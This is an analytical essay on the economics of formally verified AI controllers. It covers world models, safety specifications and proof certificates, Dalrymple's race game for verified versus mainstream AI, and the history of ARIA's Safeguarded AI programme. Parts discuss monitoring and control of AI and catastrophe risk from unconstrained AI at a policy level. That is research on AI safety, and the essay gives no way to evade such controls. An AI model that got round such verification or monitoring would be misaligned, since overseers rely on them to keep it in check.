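# Do formally verified AI controllers pay? Their economic value and the cost of the models behind them

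## What verified AI controllers are and what they are supposed to earn

A verified AI controller is an AI system that makes operating decisions, for example for a power grid or a drug factory, and comes with a mathematical proof that those decisions keep the grid or factory within stated safety limits. A separate, much simpler program checks the proof before anyone hands over control. Engineers have proved properties of software and control systems for decades. The proposal to do this for powerful AI systems is newer, as is the claim that such controllers would earn enough for companies to adopt them voluntarily. Whether they would earn enough depends on how much value they add to current operations and how much the proof and everything it requires cost.

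Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from moment to moment, so a person or program dispatches the power plants, deciding every few minutes how much each should generate. Cheap plants run first where the wires allow it, and others wait in reserve in case one fails. Storage and wind power make these decisions harder. Suppose a company trains a neural network to make them, and the network saves fuel in simulation. The grid operator will still want to know whether it might black out a city. Testing gives part of the answer, but a network that has run ten thousand simulated days without trouble may fail on a kind of day that nobody simulated.

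### Model, specification, certificate

For a stronger answer, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, require three things besides the controller.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the controller's outputs affect its surroundings. For dispatch, it would describe how fast each plant can change its output, how power flows along the lines, how often equipment fails, and how demand and wind vary. Without it, a proof could only relate the network's inputs to its outputs, not to harms such as blackouts. The *specification* is a precise statement of what must or must not happen in that model, often an upper limit on the probability of some harm. The *verifier* is the procedure that establishes how well the controller meets the specification in the model.

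Formally, the controller is a policy π, which maps the history of observations and past actions to a probability distribution over the next action. The world model m takes a state of the grid and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ gives each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability of harm, and the verifier V computes or bounds that number. The system qualifies if V(π, m) falls within a range that people have agreed to permit. The model returns a set because some uncertainties can't be given reliable probabilities. An operator can use records to estimate how often an old gas turbine trips, but no such records exist for a new kind of cyberattack, so the model lists the possibilities and the limit has to hold for every one of them.

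In the strictest case, the verifier delivers a *proof certificate*, which is evidence that a small, trusted program called a proof checker can confirm. One kind is a barrier certificate, which uses a function B that gives every state of the modelled grid a number, never below zero and at least 1 in any blackout state. If B starts at 0.0001 or less, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next with the controller in charge, then the probability of ever reaching a blackout in the model is at most 0.0001. Finding such a function for a neural network and a national grid may be extremely hard. Checking a proposed one is much easier, and Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to confirming that something is a needle rather than finding one in a haystack. They put the size of a proof checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code, which people need to trust, but they don't need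 to trust the AI that searched for the proof.

Their definition also includes some estimates that converge on the right answer as computing time grows, for cases where nobody can find a proof. But the economic argument is most distinctive when there is a checked proof, because a cheaper competitor lacks one.

### One chance in ten thousand

The best-known example of a specification comes from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds a £59 million programme on AI with quantitative safety guarantees. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, offered a limit which in slightly simplified notation reads:

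Pr [ ∃v : Harmed(v, AIController, ω) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, DoNothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here ω stands for one way that everything unknown could turn out, including the weather, equipment failures and when people switch on their kettles. The requirement compares two runs of the world model for each ω, one with the AI in charge and one with the AI doing nothing. An ω counts against the controller if some person v comes to harm in the first run but not in the second. The probability of such an ω must stay below one in 10,000. Suppose the comparison were made a million times, and somebody came to harm under the controller in 300 cases. If the same people would have come to harm anyway in 240 of those, the remaining 60 would count, which is below the limit of 100 in a million. A proof has to establish the bound without relying on a sample.

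The formula doesn't count the people a controller saves, so one that prevents a thousand injuries and causes a few new ones could still fail. It also doesn't specify a time period. A probability of one in 10,000 is a demanding standard over the life of the equipment, but if it applies to each day, the chance of at least one such event over ten years is roughly 30 per cent, assuming the days are independent.

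"DoNothing" must also be defined carefully. If it meant that no one dispatched the plants, the modelled grid would collapse, nearly everyone would be harmed in the comparison run, and almost any controller would pass. For dispatch, the sensible comparison is the method that runs the grid today. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition that avoids part of the difficulty, in which an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a stated default and some alternative would have led to a better one. The default for a household might be uninterrupted supply. They call the definition a starting point and acknowledge that it would be challenging to put into a complex world model.

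These guarantees hold only relative to the model. If the operator has recorded the wrong rating for a transformer, or unregistered solar panels push power back up the wires, the power can still fail even though the certificate remains mathematically valid. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing, where a regulator can dispute them. That seems right, although written assumptions can still be false. So they also want a runtime monitor to detect signs that the model no longer fits, and a trustworthy backup to take over. Simply switching off the controller would be dangerous in a moving car, as they point out, and also in a live grid.

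### From survival to revenue

The technical idea came before the economic claim. In 2022 David Dalrymple, writing as davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, proposed that people and AI systems together build a model of the world that humans can understand, that stakeholders state what must not happen in it, and that only policies that pass formal checking be used. The purpose was to get humanity through the period in which a badly behaved AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Dalrymple hoped the method would arrive soon enough for switching to be a strong Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off, for a coalition large enough to carry it out. A companion post, *AI Neorealism*, expressed optimism that negotiators could agree on such a strategy even if it fell short of ordinary competitiveness. The posts offered survival as the reason to take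 part and did not promise revenue.

In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), an explanatory post that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie listed a "high alignment tax" among the plan's weaknesses, meaning the extra cost of building AI safely. They wrote that the major AI labs would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. They also reported that Dalrymple believed the world model, though one of the biggest scientific projects in history, would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A commenter on the post found that very implausible and doubted that governments and labs would agree to pay the tax. The commenter also asked how anyone would run a provably safe robot factory, which they considered roughly the minimum that useful AI should be able to do. The post's roadmap included more modest tests, in which researchers would try the mathematics on a toy version of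 a video game and then on smart electricity grids.

By 2024, when Dalrymple was directing the ARIA programme, verified systems were also expected to produce "economic dividends along the way" to a safer world, worth more than 5 per cent of what unconstrained AI could earn. That threshold comes from a simple game-theoretic model. In a revised edition of *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple stated that it does not matter how safe a system is if people will not accept it in place of less safe alternatives.

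Two groups have to accept this approach, and the thesis barely distinguishes between them. AI developers and governments must decide whether to restrain their most powerful systems, while grid operators and manufacturers must decide what to buy. Fuel savings could quickly persuade a utility to buy a verified controller without persuading an AI lab to restrain its systems, unless the lab receives some of the money or is at least influenced by the utility's example.

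The thesis was meant to refute three sceptical claims, each of which concedes, for the sake of argument, the point the previous one disputed. The first is that no one can formally specify what safety means in the real world. Dalrymple planned to answer it with a tool that would let experts who are not mathematicians, such as power engineers, write and refine models and specifications of their own systems.

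The sceptic also doubts that training an AI to provably satisfy a safety specification would be economically competitive, even if people can write the specification. To answer this doubt, the programme planned to produce a learned controller for a significant complex system. The controller would have proven limits on risk and beat uncertified methods on both performance and resilience. The programme would demonstrate this only in simulation, which would not show how well the controller worked on a real system, such as a grid.

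The final objection is that even if the training works, nobody would really use the result, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. To answer it, the thesis called for an organisation that keeps such a controller in actual production. A single deployment would refute the objection as stated, but it would be weak evidence that verified controllers can win customers in general, particularly if public money had paid for the proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes a narrower focus on tooling and cybersecurity, so the programme may not settle the commercial question.

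### Whose money?

The target in the 2024 thesis was a setting where full deployment would have a net present value in the billions of pounds. In the revised edition, it was applications with benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The current programme director, Ammann, gives the same order of magnitude in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) for uses such as grid balancing and clinical trial design. The figures are compatible, because £300 million a year for ever, discounted at 5 per cent, is worth £6 billion today. But they describe benefits to society at large, so a company deciding whether to buy a controller needs a separate estimate of its own benefits.

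Invented figures for the dispatch case show how much these measures of value can differ. Suppose the plants on a grid cost £10 billion a year to run. That is roughly the total value of the activity, and it is the figure most likely to appear in a pitch. A verified controller that cuts the bill by 1 per cent saves £100 million. If a good unverified optimiser would have saved £80 million, the verified controller's *incremental value*, its gain over the best available alternative, is £20 million. If regulation also requires the operator to pass three quarters of any saving on to customers, the *captured value*, the part that reaches the owner who pays for the controller, is £5 million.

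Suppose the model, proof and approval cost £30 million before the first day of operation, and upkeep costs £2 million a year. The owner then clears £3 million a year and recovers the £30 million in ten years, ignoring interest. Someone who set the same costs against the full £100 million would expect to recover it in under four months.

The choice of baseline can also favour the verified controller. If the regulator will not allow an unverified neural network as a controller, the alternative is today's method. The whole £100 million is then incremental, the owner's quarter is £25 million, and the investment pays for itself in about sixteen months. Supporters have this situation in mind. Dalrymple looked for applications where automation already faces serious barriers because people cannot rely on it, and where a proof might be what gets an AI system approved at all. Much of the disagreement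 about the economics is over how common such applications are and whether their regulators would accept the proof.

The first cost is the world model, which engineers must build and experts must audit. The second is the specification, which takes negotiation as well as mathematics, since someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and to whom. The third is the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that strong guarantees imposed a very high burden even for fairly simple properties of software, because the work needed rare specialists, and they expected AI to take over much of it. Ammann expects that as proving scales up, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must still audit carefully. If so, much of the cost would remain even if proofs became cheap.

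Approval by a regulator or independent assessor costs money and takes time. During a two-year review, the operator forgoes whatever the controller would have saved, unless something else can do the job in the meantime. Upkeep adds to the cost after approval, because each new plant or power line changes the grid and may require engineers to revise the model and the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that these costs should fall. A company that relies on testing has to pay for new tests with every new AI system, whereas specifications and verification methods, once they exist, can serve many systems at a lower marginal cost. This argument is persuasive for a single grid whose operator replaces one neural network with a better one and keeps the model and the specification. It is less clear how much carries over to a neighboring grid with its own plants, lines and rules.

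## How much value would be enough to change behaviour

The 5 per cent threshold in the 2024 thesis is for persuading rival powers to use only verified systems for years, and does not apply to a utility deciding what to buy. During that time, each power would give up most of what unconstrained AI could earn and would worry that the other was cheating.

Dalrymple set out the game behind the threshold in an appendix to the thesis. Two identical players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, between a safe design and mainstream AI. A player who chooses the safe design uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until those systems can defend the world against rogue AI. Mainstream AI carries no such restriction.

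### The game and its payoffs

The safe choice costs money only during the wait. The share of unconstrained AI's total value that a safe player keeps is

a = a₀(1 − gᵀ) + gᵀ

where T is the length of the wait in years, a₀ is the share of unconstrained AI's value that verified systems earn during it, and g is the yearly discount factor, the worth today of £1 a year from now. Dalrymple took g from the US federal funds rate in early 2024, which was 5.33 per cent, so g is 1/1.0533. Over ten years g¹⁰ comes to 0.595. In other words, the first ten years hold about 40 per cent of all discounted value, and the years after them hold about 60 per cent. In Dalrymple's example verified systems earn 16.9 per cent of the unconstrained value for ten years, so a = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66.

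A player scores 1 for winning the race with mainstream AI that behaves well, and 0 if there is an accident, meaning a catastrophe for everyone. The chance of an accident is 50 per cent with mainstream AI and 0.6 per cent with a safe design. Players who make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a player who chooses a safe design wins only 5 per cent of the time against a mainstream rival. The loser gets 10 per cent of the winner's value if the winner chose mainstream AI, but 99 per cent if the winner chose a safe design, because Dalrymple expects a safe design to be a multilateral project.

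| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Calculation | Player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.994 × 0.995 × 0.663 | 0.66 |
| Safe | Mainstream | 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | Safe | 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.99 × 0.663 | 0.51 |
| Mainstream | Mainstream | 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10) | 0.28 |

(The 0.995 in the first row is the average of the winner's full share and the loser's 99 per cent.)

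Each player's best reply is to match its rival. Playing safe against a safe rival yields 0.66 rather than 0.51, and going mainstream against a mainstream rival yields 0.28 rather than 0.08. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, both players safe or both mainstream, in which neither can do better by changing course alone. This is called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other will turn up. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting whatever the other does.

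### Where the threshold lies

For mutual safety to be an equilibrium, the payoff from playing safe against a safe rival must be at least the payoff from defecting. With a left as an unknown, the table gives

0.989a ≥ 0.475 + 0.049a

and therefore 0.940a ≥ 0.475, so a must be at least about 0.51. But a ten-year wait already gives 0.595 when a₀ is zero. With Dalrymple's own numbers, then, verified systems could earn nothing at all for ten years and the agreement would still be an equilibrium. The earnings become necessary only if the wait exceeds about 13 years.

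The value needed depends heavily on the accident risk. If mainstream AI has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a lone defector's expected winnings rise from 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Now a must be at least 0.855/0.940, or 0.91, and a₀ must be at least (0.91 − 0.595)/0.405, so verified systems would have to earn about 78 per cent of what unrestricted AI could. If a₀ were Dalrymple's 16.9 per cent, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting against a safe rival would yield 0.89, compared with 0.66 for cooperating.

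The same calculation for other risks and discount rates gives the smallest share that verified systems must earn during a ten-year wait:

| Accident risk of mainstream AI | 1% discount rate | 5.33% discount rate | 10% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 30% | 0 | 28% | 52% |
| 15% | 0 | 65% | 77% |
| 10% | 5% | 78% | 85% |
| 5% | 58% | 90% | 94% |

The value needed to change behaviour therefore ranges from nothing to nearly everything, based on two numbers that depend little on how good verified controllers are.

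### How sure of the other side?

Even when mutual safety is an equilibrium, the players may not choose it. In Dalrymple's example, playing safe gains a player about 0.15 if the rival also plays safe and loses about 0.19 if the rival doesn't. Playing safe is therefore the better choice only if the player thinks the rival is at least 0.19/(0.15 + 0.19), or about 57 per cent, likely to do the same.

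Earnings do help here. If verified systems earned nothing during the ten years, a player would have to be 70 per cent sure that its rival would play safe before doing the same. Earning 5 per cent of the unconstrained value lowers this threshold to 66 per cent, and earning half lowers it to 41 per cent. The threshold is 50 per cent when the share earned, a₀, is about 28 per cent, so a player who has no idea what the rival will do should then play safe. For a programme meant to change the behaviour of mistrustful governments, 28 per cent seems a more useful target than the mere existence of an equilibrium, and it is well above 5 per cent.

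With a 10 per cent accident risk, extra economic value does much less to reduce the trust players need in each other. Even if verified systems earned everything that unconstrained AI could, a player would have to be 81 per cent sure that the other would choose them too, because a player in this game loses so much by falling behind a rival whose AI works.

### Is 50 per cent a fair guess?

Dalrymple argues for 50 per cent as the best guess of the accident risk when you know nothing. A guess of 50 per cent can't be more than 50 percentage points from the truth, while a guess of 10 per cent could be off by 90. (The formal version measures the distance between probability distributions, weighted by how much the outcomes differ in value, and picks the distribution whose greatest possible error is smallest.) This is a reasonable way to express complete ignorance, but governments have some evidence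 and will form their own views, which determine the game they are playing. The 0.6 per cent risk for safe designs also can't come from the same argument, which would make that 50 per cent as well.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for a country that races to superintelligence. It cites median forecasts of around 5 per cent for human extinction, and surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of similarly extreme outcomes. The survey questions were not about Dalrymple's game, so the answers are only a rough guide to the risk in it. If that risk were 15 per cent, verified systems would have to earn 65 per cent of the unconstrained value at the original discount rate.

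Dalrymple replies with a sensitivity analysis that varies the accident risk, holding a₀ at 16.6 per cent and discounting at 1 per cent a year, a rate meant for the distant future. The game is a prisoner's dilemma at low risks and a stag hunt over a wide middle range. At very high risks the players have no conflict, because each prefers safety whatever the other does. Reworking the payoffs shows that these shifts occur at risks of about 9 and 90 per cent. By this calculation, someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent can still support the agreement.

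The reply depends on the discount rate. Dalrymple chose 5.33 per cent to reflect how large flows of capital value time, and investors in AI companies are unlikely to accept 1 per cent. Many would want 10 per cent or more, at which the original example fails even with a 50 per cent accident risk. A government thinking about its citizens' grandchildren could defend the lower rate. There is also a case for it because the formula assumes that unconstrained AI earns the same amount every year. If the value of AI grows, more of it comes after the wait, and waiting sacrifices a smaller share of it. Even so, the equilibrium is fragile, because at a 1 per cent rate and a 10 per cent accident risk, a player would have to be 97 per cent sure that the other would play safe before doing the same.

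A better reply for supporters, which Dalrymple's appendix leaves out, is that the game treats human extinction as no worse than never earning anything from AI, because it scores both at zero. Few governments would score them equally. Suppose instead that, compared with a world with no AI income, a catastrophe is several times as bad as winning is good. At a 10 per cent risk and the original 5.33 per cent discount rate, the ten-year agreement is an equilibrium even with no earnings if a catastrophe is about 3.3 times as bad. If it is 9 times as bad and earnings are the original 16.9 per cent, a player needs to be only 37 per cent sure that the other will cooperate.

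*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, makes a similar argument with a simpler game in which the alternative to racing is that nobody builds superintelligence. In that game, a 10 per cent risk of doom is enough to make the race a stag hunt if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. The multiple is higher than 3.3 because players who hold off never collect the prize, whereas Dalrymple's players collect it ten years late. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) also describes a race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma" with two equilibria, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the premise that racing is each side's dominant strategy. None of these arguments relies on verified systems making money. If they are right, fear of catastrophe can be reason enough to wait, and earnings mainly make waiting cheaper.

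### Unequal players and generous winners

How much verified systems need to earn depends heavily on the assumption that the loser under a safe design keeps 99 per cent of the winner's value. If the loser kept half, verified systems in the original example would need to earn about 16 per cent, so the example's 16.9 per cent would only just be enough. With a 10 per cent accident risk, the loser would have to keep at least 80 per cent, even if verified systems earned as much as unconstrained ones. The agreement therefore needs a credible promise from whichever side ends up ahead to share the benefits, which a proof certificate for a controller can't provide.

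The promised share matters most to the weaker side. Suppose one player would win a safe race 90 per cent of the time and the loser keeps half. Everything else stays as Dalrymple set it, including the 95 per cent chance that a lone defector wins. Defecting is then worth 0.49 to either player. Cooperating is worth 0.63 to the leader, who therefore cooperates, but only 0.36 to the laggard, who defects. Restoring the 99 per cent share would remove the laggard's reason to defect, which is why this problem never arises for Dalrymple's identical players.

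Roussel and colleagues found the same pattern in a different model and named it "Subversion". In their game, two states choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and one has a head start. If the leader would win 90 per cent of the time when both paused, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that the leader should pause whenever the laggard does. The laggard should pause when the leader does only if losing control of the AI would be at least 3.7 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also identified falling behind as a cause of unsafe choices, in a laboratory-style version of the race. A pact that suits the leader may not appeal to the laggard, and economic dividends would help only if the laggard received a good part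 of them.

### Catching a defector

A lone defector in Dalrymple's game wins 95 per cent of the time, which is plausible if the other side finds out too late to respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an agreement that special hardware in AI chips would help to police. It puts the first defector's chance of winning close to 50 per cent if detection is rapid.

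That change does more for cooperation than any plausible income from verified controllers. If the rival notices the defection and also switches to mainstream AI, then with a 10 per cent accident risk and even odds, the defector gets 0.50, less than the 0.66 from keeping the agreement. The agreement holds as long as the defector's chance of winning is below about 70 per cent. With no earnings during the wait, the limit is about 62 per cent. Earning 16.9 per cent of the unconstrained value therefore adds only eight percentage points of tolerance for slow detection.

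Sceptics doubt that anyone could detect a defection in time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued in 2024 that an arms-control agreement would be unstable because "breakout" would be too easy and the fear of it too great. The post answers that a treaty in a stag hunt needs verification and assurance more than punishment. This is true of the game, but it does not make a real defection any easier to detect.

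Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also stress verification, and their model is a useful check on the role of earnings. In each round of their game, two countries develop AI at a baseline or an accelerated pace, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) may or may not arrive. Until it does, they collect interim returns, C for a country that stays at the baseline and F for one that accelerates while the other does not. If both commit to a fixed pace, cooperation is stable when

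c > (0.5 − x)(A − B) + (F − C) × p/(1 − p)

Here c is the shared harm from the risks that acceleration brings, A and B are the values of reaching AGI first and second, x is the chance that a baseline country beats an accelerating one, and p is the chance that AGI fails to arrive in a given round. The last term is the income that a cautious country forgoes before AGI arrives. If verified systems earn 16.9 per cent of what unconstrained systems earn, F is about six times C, so the danger has to outweigh both the lost income and the advantage of being first. Higher earnings from verified systems reduce the lost income, but they give a country a financial reason to be cautious only if the cautious path earns more than the fast one.

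### Five per cent and fifteen years

The main conditions in the thesis are that verified systems earn more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value and that the wait lasts less than 15 years. These figures roughly mark a corner of the stag-hunt region for a 50 per cent accident risk and a 5.33 per cent discount rate. Earnings of 5 per cent support a wait of about 14.2 years, and a 15-year wait would need 8.6 per cent. The agreement can last 13.1 years without any earnings, so earnings of 5 per cent extend it by only about one year.

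In Dalrymple's chart, the length of the wait matters much more than the earnings. The chart puts perceptions at the time at a 30-year wait and earnings of 3 per cent, where both players would rather race than wait together (deadlock). The programme was supposed to move perceptions to 13 years and 6 per cent, just inside the stag hunt. Cutting the perceived wait to 13 years would be enough even if perceived earnings fell to zero, whereas doubling the earnings without shortening the wait would keep the players in deadlock. A successful demonstration on a power grid would therefore help mostly by convincing people that the whole approach could be ready sooner, and only slightly through the money it made.

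Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, so even 5 per cent would be roughly $0.9 trillion to $1.3 trillion. The UK programme looks for applications worth £300 million (about $400 million) a year, and it would take two or three thousand of them to reach that threshold. The comparison is rough, since the estimates cover kinds of AI that an agreement might leave alone. But at a 10 per cent accident risk and the original discount rate, the required income would be $13 trillion to $20 trillion a year, which no collection of grids, factories and clinical trials is likely to provide. By 2026 Ammann considered timely international consensus less likely than before, so the economic case for verified controllers now depends mainly on their value to individual buyers.

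## Choosing a domain: the UK programme's criteria and what became of its projects

If verified controllers have to win buyers one at a time, their success depends heavily on the first job they do. A bad choice could make the idea fail for reasons unrelated to proofs, such as unsettled science or the lack of a customer. In its August 2024 call for proposals, ARIA listed twenty areas it was considering, including energy, transport, vaccine production and epidemiology. It also gave seven criteria that an area suited to an early demonstration would probably meet. Grid dispatch does well on these criteria, but epidemic policy, such as deciding when to close schools, does not.

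| Criterion | Grid dispatch | Epidemic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable: the problem comes in simple and complex versions | Yes, from three plants on one line up to a country | Yes, from one town up to a country |
| Known science: the main difficulty is not an unsolved scientific problem | Yes, the physics of power flow is settled | Doubtful, because behaviour in an outbreak is hard to model |
| Predictable: small differences at the start don't swamp the forecast | Mostly, over minutes and hours | Poor beyond a few weeks |
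| Need for trust: unreliability is what keeps AI out | Yes | Only in part |
| Freedom from bias, or a plan to deal with it | Mostly, since the data come from meters | Needs a plan, since case counts depend on who gets tested |
| Large value: billions of pounds | Yes | Yes |
| Existing baseline to compare with | Yes | For forecasts, but hardly for policies |

For the second criterion, ARIA wanted problems that are hard because "there's just a lot of moving parts", not because scientists disagree or can't take the measurements. Dispatch fits, because engineers can calculate how each plant and line behaves, and the difficulty is that thousands of them interact. A demand forecast that is 1 per cent off does little damage, because the operator corrects it within minutes. Cascading failures, in which one line tripping can bring down others, are an exception, and they are what a safety specification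 has to cover. Dispatch also has a convenient baseline, since an operator can replay last year's demand and compare what a new controller would have spent with what the current method spent.

In an epidemic, an error in the growth rate compounds. If infections double every three days, ten cases become about 10 million in 60 days, but if they double every four days, the total is about 330,000 (ignoring immunity). Early in an outbreak, scientists may be unable to tell which rate is right. A proven limit on deaths that covers both rates could be too loose to be useful, and a limit based on the slower rate could be too low. Comparing policies is also hard, because a country goes through each outbreak only once.

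The trust criterion is less obvious for epidemic policy. Mistakes cost lives, so reliability matters. But ministers would hesitate to let even a perfectly reliable controller close schools, because the decision sets some people's interests against others' and voters hold ministers responsible for it. A proof doesn't remove that obstacle. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann groups epidemiology with climate and macroeconomic modelling as areas where certified autonomy is not the goal and verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. A checker might then confirm that the parts of an epidemic model don't contradict each other, without certifying that a policy will keep deaths below a limit.

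The criteria are better suited to testing a technique than to finding profit. Known science, predictability and an existing baseline all favour areas that conventional optimisers already serve well, where the gain over the baseline may be small. The value criterion covers total attainable value rather than incremental value. Only the criterion on the need for trust relates directly to what a proof adds. None of the seven criteria covers who would pay or how long a regulator would take, although ARIA planned to judge the pilots partly on whether they had found a credible path to deployment.

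### Billions, or hundreds of millions a year

The 2024 call put the prize in a suitable domain at billions of pounds, while Ammann's 2026 figure is hundreds of millions a year "in mature deployment". The two are compatible if the yearly benefit lasts for ever, but control systems become obsolete and take time to introduce. Allowing for both:

present value = A × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ] / r ÷ (1 + r)ᵈ

Here A is the yearly benefit, r the discount rate, n the number of years the benefit lasts and d the number of years before it starts.

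At a 5 per cent discount rate, a benefit of £300 million a year for 15 years is worth £3.1 billion, which still counts as billions. If mature deployment takes ten years to reach, the value falls to £1.9 billion, or to £0.9 billion at a 10 per cent discount rate. A benefit of £100 million a year for 15 years is worth about £1 billion at 5 per cent, even if it starts at once. So the two figures agree towards the upper end of the range, or if deployment is quick and lasting.

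ARIA also used both measures during the same period. Its revised thesis of 2024 switched to yearly benefits, but its call for proposals in April 2025 still referred to billions at full deployment (ARIA, 2025). The change of wording is therefore poor evidence that ARIA lowered its expectations.

### Nine pilots

ARIA originally planned to recruit the applications teams last. After feedback on the first thesis, it moved their call to second so that real users' needs could shape the tools (ARIA, 2024). The August 2024 call offered £5.4 million for about ten pilots of 12 to 15 months. ARIA sought both product developers and organisations that might become their customers.

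The pilots were mostly preparation. Teams were to write models and specifications by hand, starting with simple test problems, and to find out what customers needed and how well current operations performed. A second phase would fund two to four full-time teams to build a proof of concept and a deployable product. The call gives the budget for this phase as £8.4 million in one place and £8.2 million in another. ARIA hoped an operator would be using a verified system in actual operations by 2028, though it called this a stretch goal.

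Nine teams were at work on the applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Their projects included:

- SAGEflex, an Oxford project to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries so that they help balance the British grid.
- A second Oxford project, to check AI systems that manage business processes against probabilistic models.
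- SAILS, led by the start-up HASH, on supply chains for medicines.
- A project by the AI company Mind Foundry on maintaining ageing bridges and other structures.
- Pilots on the design of clinical trials and on drug production.

SAGEflex is the closest of these to the dispatch example. It uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI agents learn by trial and error to control their own devices while working together. Central control of millions of devices would be too complex, and the Oxford team says grid operators have not adopted multi-agent learning because it lacks safety guarantees. If that is right, the project meets the trust criterion. But the claim comes from researchers whose project is to supply those guarantees, and operators may have other reasons to hold back. Few of these devices coordinate today, so the baseline is probably weaker than in ordinary dispatch, with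 more room for improvement. On the other hand, the model has to include when people charge their cars.

The bridges show how demanding the value criterion is. Mind Foundry's *Digital Custodians for Ageing Infrastructure* puts UK spending on maintaining 100,000 road and rail structures at £1.5 billion a year. To be worth £300 million a year through maintenance savings alone, a controller would have to cut that spending by a fifth. Preventing closures and collapses would add to its value, but much of the added benefit would go to travellers rather than to the software's buyer.

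### The plan comes apart

ARIA was still following the plan in June 2025, when it invited bids for a single £18 million award to a non-profit organisation that would develop the machine learning for the whole programme. Under the call's timetable, ARIA would choose two to four application areas by July 2026, and products or real pilot deployments would follow by the end of 2027.

The £18 million was the largest item in the £59 million programme. ARIA had offered £14.2 million for the software platform and its user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. It had also offered £3.4 million for research on social questions such as how to combine people's safety preferences, according to Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. The two phases of applications together came to less than £14 million, under a quarter of the total.

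By late November ARIA had dropped the machine-learning award. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, because many of the capabilities it was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. Dalrymple had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

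ARIA then dropped the second phase of applications, announcing in an early 2026 update on its programme page that it would not proceed with the planned call for cyber-physical applications, which involve systems such as grids where software and physical processes interact. The existing pilots would run to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

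In May 2026, Ammann's thesis moved the £18 million to tooling and made cybersecurity the first application. That month, ARIA offered £20 million for teams to build security software and prove its key properties. A separate team would try to break the software every eight weeks. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android phones. That is more than two and a half times what it had planned to spend on the second phase for physical systems.

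ARIA's 2024 call excluded verified software, though it described the field as highly suitable for a simplified version of the method. The reason given was that the AI community already accepted that verified software was possible and valuable, and ARIA's mission is to change such perceptions. By 2026 the open question was scale. Engineers had needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system core with only 9,300 lines of code. SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which presents ARIA's case, focuses on whether AI can extend such proofs to industry-grade software fast enough to matter. This reasonably answers the charge of inconsistency, but it concerns a different claim from the one about controllers.

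### Too slow, or no longer needed?

Physical domains were too slow for ARIA's programme, but they could still be profitable. Asked in an interview why the new areas looked more useful, Dalrymple replied that AI would change society sooner than expected, so the programme had to have an impact sooner, and that feedback loops in information technology are much faster. The old timetable would have left about 18 months between choosing the application areas and delivering products to industries that are slow to change their controls. The programme ends in 2027, while a grid operator can sensibly invest in something that takes eight years to introduce.

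Supporters can reply that faster progress in AI made the dedicated work unnecessary. This is close to ARIA's stated reason for dropping the machine-learning award and is convincing in that case, but it explains much less about the applications. A better general-purpose model may help to write a world model of the grid, but developers would still need access to the operator's data and a contract with the operator. If progress in AI had made dedicated applications pointless, ARIA would hardly have funded eight new ones.

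ARIA gave a different reason for cancelling the second phase. The applications were supposed to demonstrate a safer way to release AI, in which the public would get verified products instead of direct access to a powerful general-purpose model. This plan assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous models off the open market, a hypothesis ARIA now considers falsified. ARIA also judged that the need for reliable tools was most urgent in cybersecurity. Ammann also thought that an international agreement to restrict access in this way had become less likely. The revenue from grids and factories was partly meant as an argument for that agreement, so it became less important to ARIA once the agreement looked remote, although utilities had as much reason as before to want the fuel savings.

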